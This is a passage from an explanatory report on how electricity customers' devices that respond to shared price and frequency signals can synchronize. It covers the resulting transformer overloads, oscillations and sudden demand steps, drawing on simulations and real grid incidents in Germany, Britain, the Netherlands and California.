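where c(t) is the price and Δt is a quarter of an hour. The power cannot exceed the charger's limit, and the total must cover the energy the car needs. The solution is to rank the quarter-hours by price and charge at full power in the cheapest ones until the car has enough. A difference of a hundredth of a cent is enough to settle the ranking, since the formula contains no reward for spreading the demand out.

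In the simulation, a typical commute uses 9 kWh, which an 11 kW charger replaces in about 52 minutes. A car parked from 5 p.m. to 7:30 a.m. could therefore charge in any of 58 quarter-hours but needs only four. All the other cars rank the quarter-hours the same way, so they mostly choose the same four. The full model plans a week at a time, which also lets cars store some extra energy on the cheapest nights.

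Hein and colleagues applied this to a standard model of a rural German network with 99 connections and a 250 kVA transformer (one kVA equals one kilowatt for most of the devices here). They gave 30 percent of the connections an electric car, 30 percent a heat pump and 30 percent solar panels, then compared several ways of running the devices over a winter week.

| How the devices run | Highest load on the transformer, as a share of its rating |
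|---|---|
| No cars or heat pumps | 38% |
| Cars start at random times around 6 p.m. | 79% |
| All cars start at 6 p.m. or on arrival | 138% |
| Each device minimizes its own cost | 253% |
| One joint schedule minimizes the peak | 38% |

The 253 percent load is close to the maximum these devices could cause. Thirty chargers at 11 kW and thirty heat pumps at 8 kW draw 570 kW, or 228 percent of the transformer's rating, and household demand and losses can account for the rest. Nearly every charger and heat pump therefore runs at full power in the same quarter-hour. Voltage at the far end of the longest line falls to 0.87 of its normal value, below the 0.9 limit. Cars that start charging at random times make the same trips and use the same amount of charging energy that week, but cause no overload.

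The result held in most weeks when the researchers repeated the simulation with prices from 208 weeks between 2022 and 2025. In every winter, spring and autumn week, cost minimization gave a higher peak than either of the two simple charging schedules. In 16 of the 52 summer weeks, however, starting all the cars at 6 p.m. gave a higher peak than cost minimization, mostly because the lowest prices came around midday, when the model's commuters were away from home.

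Varying the heat pumps' power, efficiency and storage hardly helped either, reducing the winter peak by only 1 to 3 percent. Such differences gradually desynchronize thermostats after a pause, but here the price list synchronizes the devices again each night.

Hein and colleagues also tested a remedy that German network operators already offer, a grid fee that is higher in the evening and lower between midnight and 6 a.m. With the fee, the week's highest load occurred between midnight and 6 a.m. in 99 of 104 weeks, compared with 53 without it, because the fee was a second signal that all the devices shared. The fee never lowered the weekly peak by more than about 10 percent, and in nine weeks it raised the peak noticeably.

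Several assumptions push these numbers up. Every device knows the prices a week in advance, and the researchers gave the heat pumps far more power than the homes need, as a stress test. With cars alone, the peak at the same 30 percent share was 143 percent. A Dutch study by Panda and colleagues, cited by Hein and colleagues, found a much smaller effect at more than 1,200 public charging points, where minimizing cost raised peak demand by up to 16 percent. Drivers may leave their cars at public chargers for shorter periods, which would leave fewer hours to choose from. There is good evidence that minimizing cost raises the peak, but not that a threefold increase is typical.

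### How many devices it takes

A few devices that move to the night make the grid easier to run, because they use power when demand is low. Nardelli and Kühnlenz (2017), in *Why Smart Appliances May Result in a Stupid Energy Grid?*, put the point where this stops helping between 1 and 10 percent of appliances. If 1 percent avoid the expensive evening hours, they reduce the peak and the need for reserve power stations, but 10 percent might create another peak afterwards. These figures are an illustration in the paper's closing remarks, not simulation results.

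The turning point follows from a simple comparison. A new night peak exceeds the old evening peak when

f × κ × P > e − n

where f is the share of homes that have the device, κ is the fraction of those devices running at the busiest moment, and P is the power of each. On the right, e is the average home's demand at the evening peak and n is its demand at night. The devices' own departure from the evening lowers e, which brings the turning point closer.

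The fraction κ explains why estimates differ so much. In the German simulation, κ is close to 1. Without cars and heat pumps, the transformer never carries more than about 95 kW, and nine 11 kW chargers running together draw more than that. Nine cars on 99 connections is 9 percent, less than a third of the British threshold. In the British trial, households had different tariffs, needs and habits, and probably not every car charged at 01:00 every night. A supplier that offered every home the same tariff with one especially cheap half-hour could lower the threshold even if the number of cars stayed the same.

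Nardelli and Kühnlenz trace the problem to how engineers design such devices. An engineer usually has to make one appliance respond well to a signal, and treats everything else as given. That assumption is sound for the first thousand appliances, but it fails once the design sells widely, because "everything else" then consists largely of copies of the same appliance.

German grid frequency shows a pattern similar to the steps Bell described in Britain. Nardelli and Kühnlenz averaged more than a year of data by time of day and found spikes at every full hour and smaller ones at every quarter-hour. They attribute these to the timing of the wholesale market, so the spikes are not evidence about household devices.

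### Batteries that are all empty at once

A home battery can shift almost any of a household's demand, and these batteries are spreading quickly. Energy-Storage.news' *Reliability outlook improves, but Australia’s NEM still needs system security investment* reports that Australian households have added 2.4 GW of batteries since a subsidy began in July 2025. The country's grid operator estimates that virtual power plants or similar schemes coordinate only about 14 percent of consumer batteries, while the rest act on their own settings.

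The simulation by Han and colleagues, in which home batteries synchronized into extreme peaks, gives every household the same battery and the same rule. Each hour, the controller compares the market price with an acceptable price:

acceptable price = k + (q − k)S

S is the battery's level of charge, from 0 when it is empty to 1 when it is full. The battery charges only when the price is below a threshold, which falls from k to q as the battery fills. In the paper's example, k is 40 cents per kWh and q is 20, so a half-full battery charges when the price is below 30. One sentence in the paper states this relationship the wrong way round, but the formula is correct. When the price is below the threshold, the household takes its normal demand from the grid and charges the battery at a fixed maximum rate. Otherwise it runs on the battery until that is empty.

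Han and colleagues wrote the form of the rule by hand, then searched in simulation for the values of k and q that minimize one household's costs. Training a learned control policy is a much larger version of this search. Because the households have the same equipment and face the same prices, the same k and q are best for all of them. A policy monoculture can therefore arise even if each home tunes its controller separately.

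With a large 40 kWh battery, the rule cuts a household's average cost of electricity by more than three quarters, but it also removes the load diversity that normally keeps total demand in a narrow bell curve around its average. Total demand is then rarely in the middle of its range. It is often near zero, when nearly every home is running on its battery, and often near its maximum, when nearly every home is charging.

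The maximum is easy to work out:

highest total demand ≈ N × (charging power + average household demand)

Each household uses 0.5 kW on average, or 12 kWh a day. A 10 kWh battery that charges at a fifth of its capacity per hour adds 2 kW. The total is 2.5 kW per household, five times the normal demand, so 1,000 homes that used to draw a steady 500 kW now sometimes draw 2,500 kW. Without batteries, demand in the simulation never reached twice its average. The new peaks are not rare. If demand were always either zero or at its maximum, it would have to be at the maximum for one hour in five to keep the same average.

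The most revealing peaks follow a long period of high prices. The batteries run down one after another until all are empty, so households no longer differ in charge. Every controller will then charge its battery at any price below k. If the price falls from 60 cents to 39, all the batteries start charging in the same hour, the battery equivalent of cold load pickup. Because 39 cents is only about the average price in the model, this surge can come while generation is still scarce.

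Nardelli and Kühnlenz found the same pattern in a simpler simulation of washing machines. Each machine starts when the price is low enough to meet its threshold. These thresholds slowly converge while prices stay high, so the first lower price starts many machines together.

How severe the peaks become depends on how quickly prices change and how large the batteries are. If prices change slowly, the batteries run out long before cheap power returns, so households have to buy at high prices, and both extreme peaks and large savings become unlikely. Extreme peaks are possible only above a certain battery capacity, and increasing capacity further makes them less frequent but higher. The model leaves out forecasts and differences between batteries. In the model, the price also stays the same when thousands of homes start to buy, which is reasonable for one town but not for a whole country.

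### A shortage warning as the common signal

Large commercial batteries may respond to a different kind of signal. Britain's capacity market pays the owners of power stations and batteries to be available when electricity is scarce. When NESO expects a shortage, it issues a capacity market notice about four hours ahead. The owner of a battery that is not full then has a reason to charge it immediately, to deliver what the contract requires.

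An independent panel that reviews NESO's work for the government describes the risk in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Panel of Technical Experts Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026). If many batteries charge after a notice, they add demand just as supply is running short, and this "may result in a fast descent into a stress event". The notice could then help cause the shortage it warns of, even though every owner is trying to meet an obligation.

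The panel, not NESO, raised this concern. It devoted one paragraph to the subject, gave no estimate of the extra demand, and suggested that forecasts of peak demand in a shortage may need to include it. Press reports in July 2026 made the concern sound more dramatic than the panel had. An article that Welborn (2026) reposted as *Britain's Battery Boom 'Risks Overwhelming the Grid'* said that batteries "could bring down the grid".

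The severity of the effect would depend on how full the batteries are when the notice arrives and how much spare generation remains. Four hours is enough to fill a two-hour battery from empty. If some spare generation remains early in that period, charging then helps, because the batteries can return most of the energy when the shortage is worst. If supply is already tight, or if many owners put off charging until the last hour, charging would deepen the shortage before the batteries could relieve it.

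## Can devices that respond to the grid make it oscillate?

Grid frequency and real-time prices change when devices respond to them, unlike a tariff posted in advance. If the joint response is too strong or too late, it turns a shortage into a surplus. The devices then respond to the surplus, and the swings can outlast the original disturbance. Simulations produce such oscillations easily. The clearest real case comes from the Dutch electricity market, where fast batteries, wind farms and solar parks respond to the same price. There is much less evidence from household programmes.

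Total demand, the price and the grid frequency can each oscillate, and one can do so without the others. A thousand air conditioners switching together can overload a neighborhood line without visibly moving the frequency of a national grid. A price can swing while reserves hold the frequency steady. (Voltage can oscillate too, as it has in Australia.)

### How a correction becomes an over-correction

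Suppose generation falls short by D megawatts, and a fleet cuts its demand in proportion to the shortage it last observed. The size of the cut divided by the observed shortage is the gain, g. One step later:

next shortage = D − g × (last observed shortage)

Let D be the shortage before the devices respond, and let g be the response, in MW, to each MW of shortage at the previous step. The shortage is steady at D / (1 + g), and each step multiplies the distance from that point by −g. If D is 400 MW and g is 0.5, the shortage goes from 400 to 200, 300 and 250 MW and settles near 267 MW, which other reserves can cover. If g is 1.5, a 400 MW shortage becomes a surplus of 200 MW, then a shortage of 700 MW and a surplus of 650 MW. The swings grow until the fleet has no more devices to switch. The fleet overshoots because each device acts on information from before the others responded.

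On/off devices with identical thresholds have a very high gain because a tiny change in frequency can switch the whole fleet. Suppose a 50 Hz grid has 120 GW·s of stored energy. Water heaters drawing a total of 1 GW switch off one second after the frequency falls below 49.9 Hz and switch back on one second after it rises above 49.9 Hz. A power station producing 0.4 GW then fails, and no other reserve responds.

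| Time | Event | Power balance | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The power station fails | 0.4 GW short | 50.00 Hz, falling |
| 1.2 s | Frequency crosses the threshold | 0.4 GW short | 49.90 Hz, falling |
| 2.2 s | All the heaters switch off | 0.6 GW surplus | 49.82 Hz, rising |
| 2.9 s | Frequency crosses the threshold again | 0.6 GW surplus | 49.90 Hz, rising |
| 3.9 s | All the heaters switch on | 0.4 GW short | 50.03 Hz, falling |
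| 5.4 s | Frequency crosses the threshold again | 0.4 GW short | 49.90 Hz, falling |
| 6.4 s | All the heaters switch off | 0.6 GW surplus | 49.82 Hz, rising |

The cycle then repeats every 4.2 seconds, with demand falling by 1 GW and rising by 1 GW each time. Demand never settles because restoring the balance would take a cut of 0.4 GW, and the fleet can only cut 0 or 1 GW.

With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the frequency would swing only a tenth as far, but the heaters would switch ten times as often and demand would still jump by 1 GW. A 0.3 GW fleet would only slow the fall in frequency, so it could not over-correct. Engineers often prevent rapid switching by separating the thresholds for switching off and on. If the heaters came back on only above 50.1 Hz, the cycle would lengthen to about eight seconds, but the frequency would rise to more than 50.2 Hz. Giving the heaters different thresholds,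 which Kasis and Lestas have studied, lets some switch off while the rest stay on. In a real grid, power stations and batteries would also respond and could damp the cycle.

Feedback from loads can also be stable. In *Optimal load-side control for frequency regulation in smart grids*, Mallada, Zhao and Low (2014) designed controllers that let loads restore the frequency after a disturbance. They proved that the system always settles, even when the designer does not know the loads' exact parameters. The proof applies to their controllers in a mathematical model of the grid, not to a large block of devices that share one threshold and respond after a delay.

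### Air conditioners that bid for electricity

Transactive control is a proposed way to coordinate devices through a small local market. Nazir and Hiskens (2017), in *Load Synchronization and Sustained Oscillations Induced by Transactive Control*, simulated such a market with 1,000 air conditioners, each following a hand-written policy rather than a learned one. Every five minutes, each unit bids between $10 and $50 per MWh, bidding more the warmer its house is relative to the owner's set-point. A coordinator announces a base price and, if demand at that price would exceed the capacity of the local line, raises the price until demand fits. The line's capacity is 70 percent of what all the units could draw together. A unit runs if its thermostat calls for cooling and its bid is at least as high as the final price.

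In one simulation, the base price stayed at $42 for six hours, dropped to $20 for another six and then fell to $9. At $42 most units stayed off at first, and after about 200 minutes the houses had drifted to similar temperatures. At $20 so many units called for power that demand stayed at the line's limit. At $9 demand began to oscillate widely and repeatedly hit the limit.

The high price, like the half-hour pause in the thermostat example, erased the differences between houses. The bidding then kept the units synchronized. Houses at similar temperatures make similar bids, so their units start, cool and drop out of the market together.

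Demand fluctuated sharply even when the base price moved only between $20 and $30, because many bids were close to the price and a small change could switch all of those units. When the price alternated between $14 and $24, the line's limit caused a faster oscillation in which groups of units took turns running. A few groups with similar bids were enough to make demand oscillate, without the whole fleet synchronizing.

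Giving the houses different set-points did not remove the oscillation. A bid depends on how far a house is from its own set-point, so a house at 21 °C and another at 23 °C can still bid the same amount at the same time. Nazir and Hiskens's results suggest that, to prevent oscillation, diversity must affect the quantity that triggers switching, which here is the bid. The oscillation is mainly in demand. The price responds only when the line is full, and the model does not include grid frequency.

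### How quickly a fleet synchronizes

In a later paper, *Analysis of synchronization in load ensembles* (2021), Nazir and Hiskens calculate whether a control scheme will synchronize a fleet and how long that takes. They divide the thermostat's band into narrow temperature ranges and record the share of units in each range, separately for units that are on and off. This list of shares, x, changes from one update to the next as follows:

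x after the next update = B A^τ x

A describes how temperatures drift in one unit of time, and τ is the time between updates. B describes the switching at each update. In the market version, every unit above a cutoff temperature turns on and every unit below it turns off.

The eigenvalues of the combined matrix B A^τ are the factors by which different patterns in the fleet grow or shrink at each update. The largest is always 1, and its pattern is the distribution that the fleet approaches in the long run. If this pattern is narrow, the control itself synchronizes the fleet. The second-largest eigenvalue, λ₂, sets the speed. The number of updates needed to shrink the slowest remaining pattern to a fraction ε of its original size is

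log(ε) / log(|λ₂|)

With ε at one part in 100,000, this takes 17 updates if λ₂ is 0.5 and only 8 if it is 0.2.

Those values illustrate the formula, but patterns decayed more slowly in the simulated markets. With updates every ten minutes and a cutoff four-fifths of the way up the temperature band, |λ₂| was 0.65 at its lowest. With half-hourly updates it was 0.87. At these rates, the slowest pattern takes about an hour to shrink to a tenth of its size in the ten-minute market and eight and a half hours in the half-hourly one. The ten-minute market also had the stronger tendency to synchronize, so frequent updates can give the operator finer control but also bunch devices faster.

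In hot weather, the half-hourly market with the high cutoff had an eigenvalue of −1, which corresponds to a pattern that reverses at every update and never fades. With the paper's parameters, this can happen when it is 34 °C outdoors, because an idle house then warms by 0.35 °C in half an hour and a running unit cools its house by the same amount. The cutoff is 20.6 °C. In a house at 20.7 °C, the unit runs until the next update, cooling the house to 20.35 °C. The market then switches the unit off, and half an hour later the house is back at 20.7 °C. Total demand is steady if half the fleet runs while the other half is off, but if an earlier event has left most units running at the same time, demand rises and falls once an hour for as long as the weather and the cutoff stay the same.

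Random decisions do not always prevent synchronization. Nazir and Hiskens also simulated a scheme with alternating phases, which signaled a small random fraction of units to switch on in one phase and off in the next. In mild weather the houses' temperatures still converged strongly, and longer phases increased the convergence.

### When devices must rest between switches

Most air conditioners have a built-in lockout, a short period after each switch during which the compressor cannot switch back. The lockout protects the machine but limits how often a controller can use it. *Nonlinear Behavior in High-Frequency Aggregate Control of Thermostatically Controlled Loads* (Granitsas, Hiskens and Mathieu, 2024) shows that fast commands can interact with this limit to cause a slow oscillation.

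The researchers simulated 1,000 identical air conditioners that together drew about 750 kW. Every two seconds, a central controller compared their predicted demand with a target and broadcast the probability with which units at each temperature should switch. Each unit used a random number to decide whether to switch. The target rose and fell in a smooth wave, and they shortened its period in steps from 30 minutes to 30 seconds.

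The fleet followed slow waves accurately. When the waves' period fell below about 100 seconds, the fleet followed them less accurately, and a second, much slower swing appeared in total demand. The controller had to switch so many units at the start that it soon had hardly any left, because each unit was locked out for about five minutes after switching. The first units then became available together, and the controller immediately switched them again, which locked them out together for another five minutes. The slow swing in demand followed the rise and fall in the number of available units.

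Variety among the houses made the oscillation fade faster but did not prevent it. Gradually increasing the controller's strength over the first 13 minutes worked better, because fewer units entered lockout at the same time. The average tracking error also fell, from 6.83 to 6.55 percent.

Granitsas and colleagues deliberately made the test severe by using a five-minute lockout after every switch. More realistic lockouts are three minutes after switching off and 30 seconds after switching on. With these shorter lockouts, oscillations became evident only when the target wave was larger. They also expect real control signals to contain too little fast variation to produce such a clear effect, although the supply of available units could still run out periodically. The simulation covers only demand, and they leave the effect on the grid to future work.

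When loads that serve as reserve rebound, the operator may have to call on reserve again to cover the rebound, which can create a similar feedback loop on a longer timescale. Lütolf and colleagues studied this effect in frequency reserves and found that it was negligible in normal operation but caused unstable power oscillations under worst-case assumptions.

The loop could become unstable if each activation of the reserve leads to a larger one. For a simple estimate, suppose each megawatt of load held back later returns as r megawatts of extra demand, and such loads supply a share s of the reserve. Each activation then leads to another that is r × s times as large, so the sequence dies out if r × s is below 1. In the earlier example of 10,000 air conditioners, a cut of 16 MW led to a peak 28.5 MW above normal, so r is about 1.8. The sequence would then grow only if thermostatic loads supplied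 more than about 56 percent of the reserve. The example used identical houses and a full half-hour pause, so a real fleet would probably tolerate a larger share.

### How strongly demand can react to a price

The gain of a price loop depends on how much demand changes when the price moves. Krause, Börries and Bornholdt (2013), in *Econophysics of adaptive power markets*, found that a simple rule can make this change extreme. They simulated a million consumers, each with a task that can wait, such as a load of washing. A consumer buys when the price drops below a personal limit. The limit then falls, because the need is satisfied, and later rises in occasional random steps.

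On average, 979 consumers bought at any moment, but peaks were more than a hundred times higher. Prices fell below half the average only 0.14 percent of the time, but 16 percent of all consumption took place at those prices. The consumers did well individually, paying about 35 percent less than the average price.

In this model, demand rises more than a thousandfold as the price falls across its usual range, so a price drop equal to a tenth of the average nearly triples demand. Krause and colleagues conclude that a market with such consumers could hardly settle on an equilibrium price. However, they did not simulate that market, because their prices were fixed in advance and so did not react to demand. The model therefore shows a very high gain but not an oscillation caused by feedback. It also leaves out demand that people cannot postpone, and including it would make the peaks smaller relative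 to total demand.

Measurements from real homes show a much weaker response. In the EcoGrid EU project on the Danish island of Bornholm, 1,900 homes received a new electricity price every five minutes, and automatic controllers adjusted their consumption. *The Cobweb Effect in Balancing Markets with Demand Response* (Larsen, Pinson and colleagues, 2015) estimated from the 2014 data that a price cut of €10 per MWh raised the homes' joint demand by at most 36 kW, or 19 watts per home. The main response peaked 20 minutes after the price change and lasted 90 minutes. Demand then fell below normal because the controllers had only changed when the homes used electricity.

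Even this weak response caused oscillations when the researchers simulated it across all of Denmark. Economists call this the cobweb effect and first described it in markets for goods such as crops. A high price leads growers to plant too much, the next harvest lowers the price, and growers then plant too little. The swings tend to grow if the side of the market that reacts late is more sensitive to price than the other side.

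In the simulation, power stations had to correct the swings. Their upward and downward adjustments totalled 1.4 GWh a day without demand response and 4.7 GWh a day with it. Larsen and colleagues traced most of the increase to an error in the market's model of the homes. In that model, a lower price increased demand immediately and had no later effect. When demand dropped 90 minutes afterwards, the drop counted as a new imbalance and the market changed the price again. Including the later drop in the model cut the adjustments to 2.3 GWh a day.

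The market also became more stable when it recalculated less often, although prices still applied to five-minute periods. But a 45-minute interval, which matched the power stations' minimum running time, made the swings worse. With the original design, demand response reduced total benefit to society once more than about 30 percent of Danish consumption behaved like the EcoGrid homes. That estimate covers winter, when electric heating provides much of the flexibility, and depends on the prices at which power stations offered to adjust their output.

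### Batteries that correct the same imbalance

In some countries, grid operators publish a price every minute or every few minutes to encourage companies to help balance supply and demand. When power is short, the price rises and battery owners earn money by discharging. This response is voluntary, so the operator does not know in advance how large it will be. *Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models* (Bruninx, Decuyper and colleagues, 2026) simulated what would happen in Belgium if more batteries took part.

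Each battery receives the price two minutes late. It discharges at full power when the latest price it has received is above one threshold, charges at full power when that price is below another, and otherwise does nothing. The researchers wrote the form of this rule by hand and fitted its two thresholds to prices from 2022, so it is about the simplest policy that could count as learned. They used three sets of thresholds for owners with different attitudes to risk, then ran the batteries on data from 2023.

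With 200 MW of batteries, the operator's balancing costs were about 12.5 percent lower than without them. As the fleet grew further, it over-corrected more often, and the operator had to pay for other reserve to undo the excess. From 450 MW, costs were higher than with no extra batteries. The size of the imbalances helps explain this. The Belgian price formula treats any imbalance above 150 MW as extreme, and a 450 MW fleet can easily turn a shortage of that size into a surplus within one update.

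The thresholds may have contributed. They were fitted to 2022 prices from a market without the simulated batteries, so they could not account for the fleet's own effect on the price.

Battery owners would have little reason to stop responding to the price. Their profit per megawatt fell as the fleet grew, but responding remained profitable even after total costs had begun to rise. Payments in Belgium depend on the average imbalance over 15 minutes, which hides much of the swing from minute to minute. As the fleet grew, the one-minute imbalances became clearly larger while the 15-minute averages hardly changed, so the operator would have to correct swings that barely appear in its billing figures.

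Bruninx and colleagues tested two other price formulas that the Belgian operator, Elia, had proposed. One, which averages the prices of different reserves, gave the lowest costs from 300 MW upwards. The overall pattern was the same with all three formulas. Elia's *Design note real time price II imbalance price formula evolutions* (2025) lists discouraging oscillations within the 15-minute period among the aims of its reform. Better forecasts are another possible remedy. *Predicting and Publishing Accurate Imbalance Prices Using MCTS* (2024) describes a method that estimates how batteries will react to a price before publishing it. The batteries in its simulation use learned control policies. In the more realistic test, the published prices were 12.8 percent more accurate than those from Belgium's current method, but more accurate prices do not necessarily reduce oscillations.

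### What has happened in practice

The Netherlands has already had such oscillations. In November 2024 the grid operator, TenneT, reported that its reserves had swung by up to 1 GW because market participants reacted quickly to the price data it published (*Insights from Game Theory into the Impact of Smart Balancing*, 2025). TenneT responded by delaying publication of the data.

Delay causes over-correction, but a longer delay can also make people respond less. A trader who sees only old data risks buying after the shortage is over, so some traders will hold back, which lowers the gain. Whether a longer delay helps depends on which effect is larger. Larsen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which delaying the price sent to customers greatly improved stability.

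Over-correction remained common in the Netherlands after the change. According to a summary of TenneT's latest market report by Withthegrid, an energy technology company, the imbalance changed direction in 27 percent of quarter-hours in 2025, up from 17 percent in 2024. TenneT attributes the rise partly to fast solar, wind and battery installations following the same price, and partly to closer links with a European platform for sharing reserves. A single change of direction is not yet an oscillation, so these figures are better evidence of the conditions for oscillation than of oscillation itself.

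Even a few participants may be enough to overcorrect an imbalance. *Insights from Game Theory* models two companies that learn from repeated experience whether to respond to an imbalance. In a significant fraction of cases, they settled on behavior that created a new imbalance in the opposite direction. The companies learned only whether to take part, so the model does not test a learned control policy copied across many devices. Energiforsk's *Study on publication of price information for balancing markets* (2026) also lists overreaction among the risks of publishing prices close to real time, alongside benefits such as lower costs and more flexibility.

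The Dutch oscillations were in reserve power, and the evidence does not show that they made the grid frequency oscillate. The Netherlands shares its frequency with most of continental Europe, where a 1 GW swing changes the frequency much less than it would on a smaller grid such as Britain's.

Household programmes offer no equally clear example. EcoGrid had real homes and prices, but the oscillations Larsen and colleagues describe come from their national simulation. They caution against comparing the simulation directly with the EcoGrid demonstration, which used a local measure of imbalance and had extra delays. The closest physical evidence is the refrigerator experiment that Bomela and colleagues describe, but it involved far too few appliances to disturb a national grid.

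## How much simultaneous switching can a power grid survive?

A grid operator lists the sudden losses that the grid must absorb without cutting off any customers, buys enough reserve to cover the largest, and relies on cruder defences for anything worse. The size of that largest loss is a first estimate of how much simultaneous switching the grid can survive. The limit also depends on how fast the change happens and whether the operator expected it.

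### The largest loss that operators plan for

Sygensys' *Resilient Electrical Vehicle Charging* (2022), a study for Britain's grid operator, describes the listed events as severe ones "for which the lights must stay on". Most are the failure of a single large component, such as a reactor or an undersea cable. The British planning standard limits the loss from a single failure to 1.8 GW. From day to day, the grid operator, NESO, covers the largest loss that could occur with the units then running, which is often smaller. Continental European countries run their grids as one synchronized system and share a reserve to cover a loss of 3 GW, about the output of two large reactors.

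| | Britain | Continental Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sudden loss that the rules cover | 1.8 GW | 3 GW |
| Lowest acceptable frequency after that loss | 49.2 Hz, with a return to 49.5 Hz within a minute | 49.2 Hz, settling at 49.8 Hz or above |
| Frequency at which relays start to disconnect customers | 48.8 Hz | 49.0 Hz |

Three gigawatts is around 1 percent of demand on the continent, but the smaller British figure of 1.8 GW can be nearly a tenth of British demand on a quiet summer night. Fewer generators are spinning at night, so the grid also stores less kinetic energy, and cheap tariffs encourage people to charge their cars then.

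When a grid loses more supply than it was planned to withstand, relays disconnect whole districts in blocks, whether or not the customers there contributed to the problem. The *2026 General Power System Risk Review Report* (2026) from AEMO, Australia's market operator, also describes a scheme for surpluses, which disconnects generators when the frequency rises too far.

If the blocks are too small or disconnect too late, the frequency keeps falling. Below 47.5 Hz, British rules require power stations to stay connected for only 20 seconds, and each one that disconnects deepens the shortage. If this continues, the whole grid shuts down, and the operator has to rebuild it from the few stations that can start without outside power.

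A grid with plenty of power can also collapse if its voltage rises out of control, and power reserves give little protection against this. Frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid, but voltage varies from place to place and tends to rise where lines carry little power. Equipment that disconnects because the voltage is too high can push it even higher. AEMO describes the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 as a rapid, uncontrolled rise in voltage followed by the loss of effective voltage control.

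### The British power cut of August 2019

On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. The Hornsea offshore wind farm and the Little Barford gas power station lost output. Hundreds of megawatts of small generators also disconnected, because the disturbance on the national grid triggered protective settings meant for faults on the local line. Britain lost about 1.7 GW of generation in 76 seconds, but the operator was holding reserve for only 1 GW, the largest single loss it expected that afternoon.

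When the frequency reached 48.8 Hz, relays cut off about 5 percent of demand. This last line of defence worked, and the frequency was back to normal in about five minutes. According to Ofgem's report on the incident, quoted by Sygensys, over a million customers lost power and more than 500 rail services were disrupted. The local networks had reconnected everyone within 45 minutes.

The railways took much longer to recover because of a shared flaw. About sixty trains from one Siemens family shut down when the frequency dropped below 49 Hz. Drivers could restart the trains with older software, but those with a newer version needed a technician with a laptop. Until then, nobody had noticed that the update, which was meant as an improvement, stopped drivers from restarting the trains after this rare kind of shutdown.

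Britain then hurried to change the protective settings on its small generators. *Resilient Electric Vehicle Charging* (2022), a second report that Sygensys wrote for National Grid ESO, NESO's predecessor, puts the cost of that programme at more than £30 million.

### Two percent of the electric cars

Sygensys estimated how large a step in demand electric cars could cause. It took forecasts of 12 to 26 million electric cars in Britain in 2035, a typical home charger of 7 kW, and a case in which 2 percent of the chargers switch on at the same moment:

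12 million × 0.02 × 7 kW = 1.7 GW

26 million × 0.02 × 7 kW = 3.6 GW

The 2 percent is an illustration, and the study gives no probability for it. Whether it is a lot depends on how many cars would start charging anyway. According to National Grid ESO, about one car in eight would be charging at the evening peak if nobody managed the timing. If each charge lasts two hours, roughly 0.1 percent of the cars start in any one minute, so 2 percent starting at once equals about 20 minutes of ordinary starts. A tariff boundary could easily cause that. Other possible causes in the study include a price step sent by mistake, a software error at a carmaker or aggregator, and an attack.

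Sygensys calls such a step "significantly more severe" than the loss of August 2019. That is fair for the upper figure, which is about twice the 2019 loss. With stored energy at NESO's old minimum and no reserve acting, a step that large would take the frequency to the relay threshold in about 1.6 seconds. The lower figure is about the same size as the 2019 loss and just within the 1.8 GW that the planning standard covers, but it would happen all at once and might still exceed the reserve held on a particular night. Sygensys sells technology for making chargers support the grid, so it has an interest in the problem looking urgent.

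Britain has survived a step of this size before. After the 1990 World Cup semi-final between England and West Germany, viewers put their kettles on and demand rose by about 2.8 GW, still the record for a television audience. The operator knew when the match would end and had power stations ready, and the rise took minutes. The operator also knows when a scheduled tariff change will happen, but would get no warning of a mistaken price or a failed server. Random delays in chargers would spread the step into a ramp, but Sygensys warns that with enough price-driven demand, even the ramp could be several gigawatts and very steep.

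#### How many devices one company controls

About 257,000 chargers drawing 7 kW each would add up to the 1.8 GW that Britain plans for, and about 429,000 would add up to the continent's 3 GW. Kraken counted over 500,000 devices in July 2025, more than either number, but they average only about 4 kW and serve customers on more than one grid. Howland (2026) reports that Google's virtual power plant in PJM exceeds 1 GW, which is well within what a grid that size can absorb.

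Solar inverters, which convert the output of panels to alternating current, are more concentrated. In a 2025 study for the trade association SolarPower Europe, the consultancy DNV found that more than a dozen manufacturers each had well over 3 GW of inverters installed in Europe. Many manufacturers can change their inverters' settings remotely, so one faulty update could in principle cause a loss of power larger than the continental reserve.

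These totals overstate how much power could switch at once. A charger can add demand only if a car is plugged in and not yet full, and it can drop demand only if it is charging. Solar inverters do nothing at night. Updates also usually take hours or days to reach a whole fleet. A company's real exposure at a given hour may be a small fraction of its total.

National Grid ESO's study proposes adding "digital contingencies", such as the failure of an aggregator's computer system or an internet provider, to the list of planned losses, which was written with physical equipment in mind. Operators would first need better data. In 2022, makers and aggregators had little or no duty to tell the operator how many devices they had or how the devices behaved. The study warns that if one maker's chargers malfunctioned together, the operator would have no way to trace the cause.

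The same devices can weaken the emergency defences. Operators sometimes lower the voltage slightly to reduce demand, but a charger designed to use constant power draws more current to compensate. If relays cut off a district where cars are feeding power back into the grid, the grid loses that supply along with the demand, so the cut helps less than planned.

Estimates of how many hijacked appliances an attacker would need vary widely, largely because the studies assume different grids and different levels of protection.

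### Solar inverters with a common threshold

The clearest case of a harmful shared setting came from a German safety rule that once required solar inverters on local networks to disconnect immediately when the frequency rose above 50.2 Hz. The rule made sense when few rooftops had solar panels, because a high frequency means too much generation. But by 2011, inverters with this setting could supply several times the 3 GW that Europe held in reserve. On a sunny day, a modest surplus could have pushed the frequency past 50.2 Hz, and the inverters would have all disconnected together, turning the surplus into a huge shortage within a fraction of a second.

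In November 2006, the continental grid split into three parts, and the frequency in the north-eastern part rose well above the 50.2 Hz threshold. Germany had far fewer solar panels at the time.

Engineers first let manufacturers spread the thresholds of new inverters between 50.3 and 51.5 Hz, so that solar panels would disconnect in small groups. From 2012, a new standard made output fall gradually as the frequency rose, by 40 percent of its current level for each hertz above 50.2. The old inverters were harder to fix. A 2012 government order required changes to more than 300,000 solar installations, many of which needed a visit from an electrician. The case shows that a shared threshold can create a serious hazard and that fixing installed equipment is slow. The mass disconnection that Germany feared never happened, so there is no measurement of the damage it would have caused.

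On 16 August 2016, a wildfire in southern California caused a series of faults on high-voltage lines. After one of them, the grid lost about 1,200 MW of solar generation, even though the protection system had cleared the fault correctly. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's grids, found two causes. Inverters producing about 700 MW had calculated from the distorted voltage that the frequency was below 57 Hz and disconnected immediately, although the true frequency never went below 59.8 Hz. Most of the remaining loss came from inverters that were set to stop feeding in power while the voltage was low.

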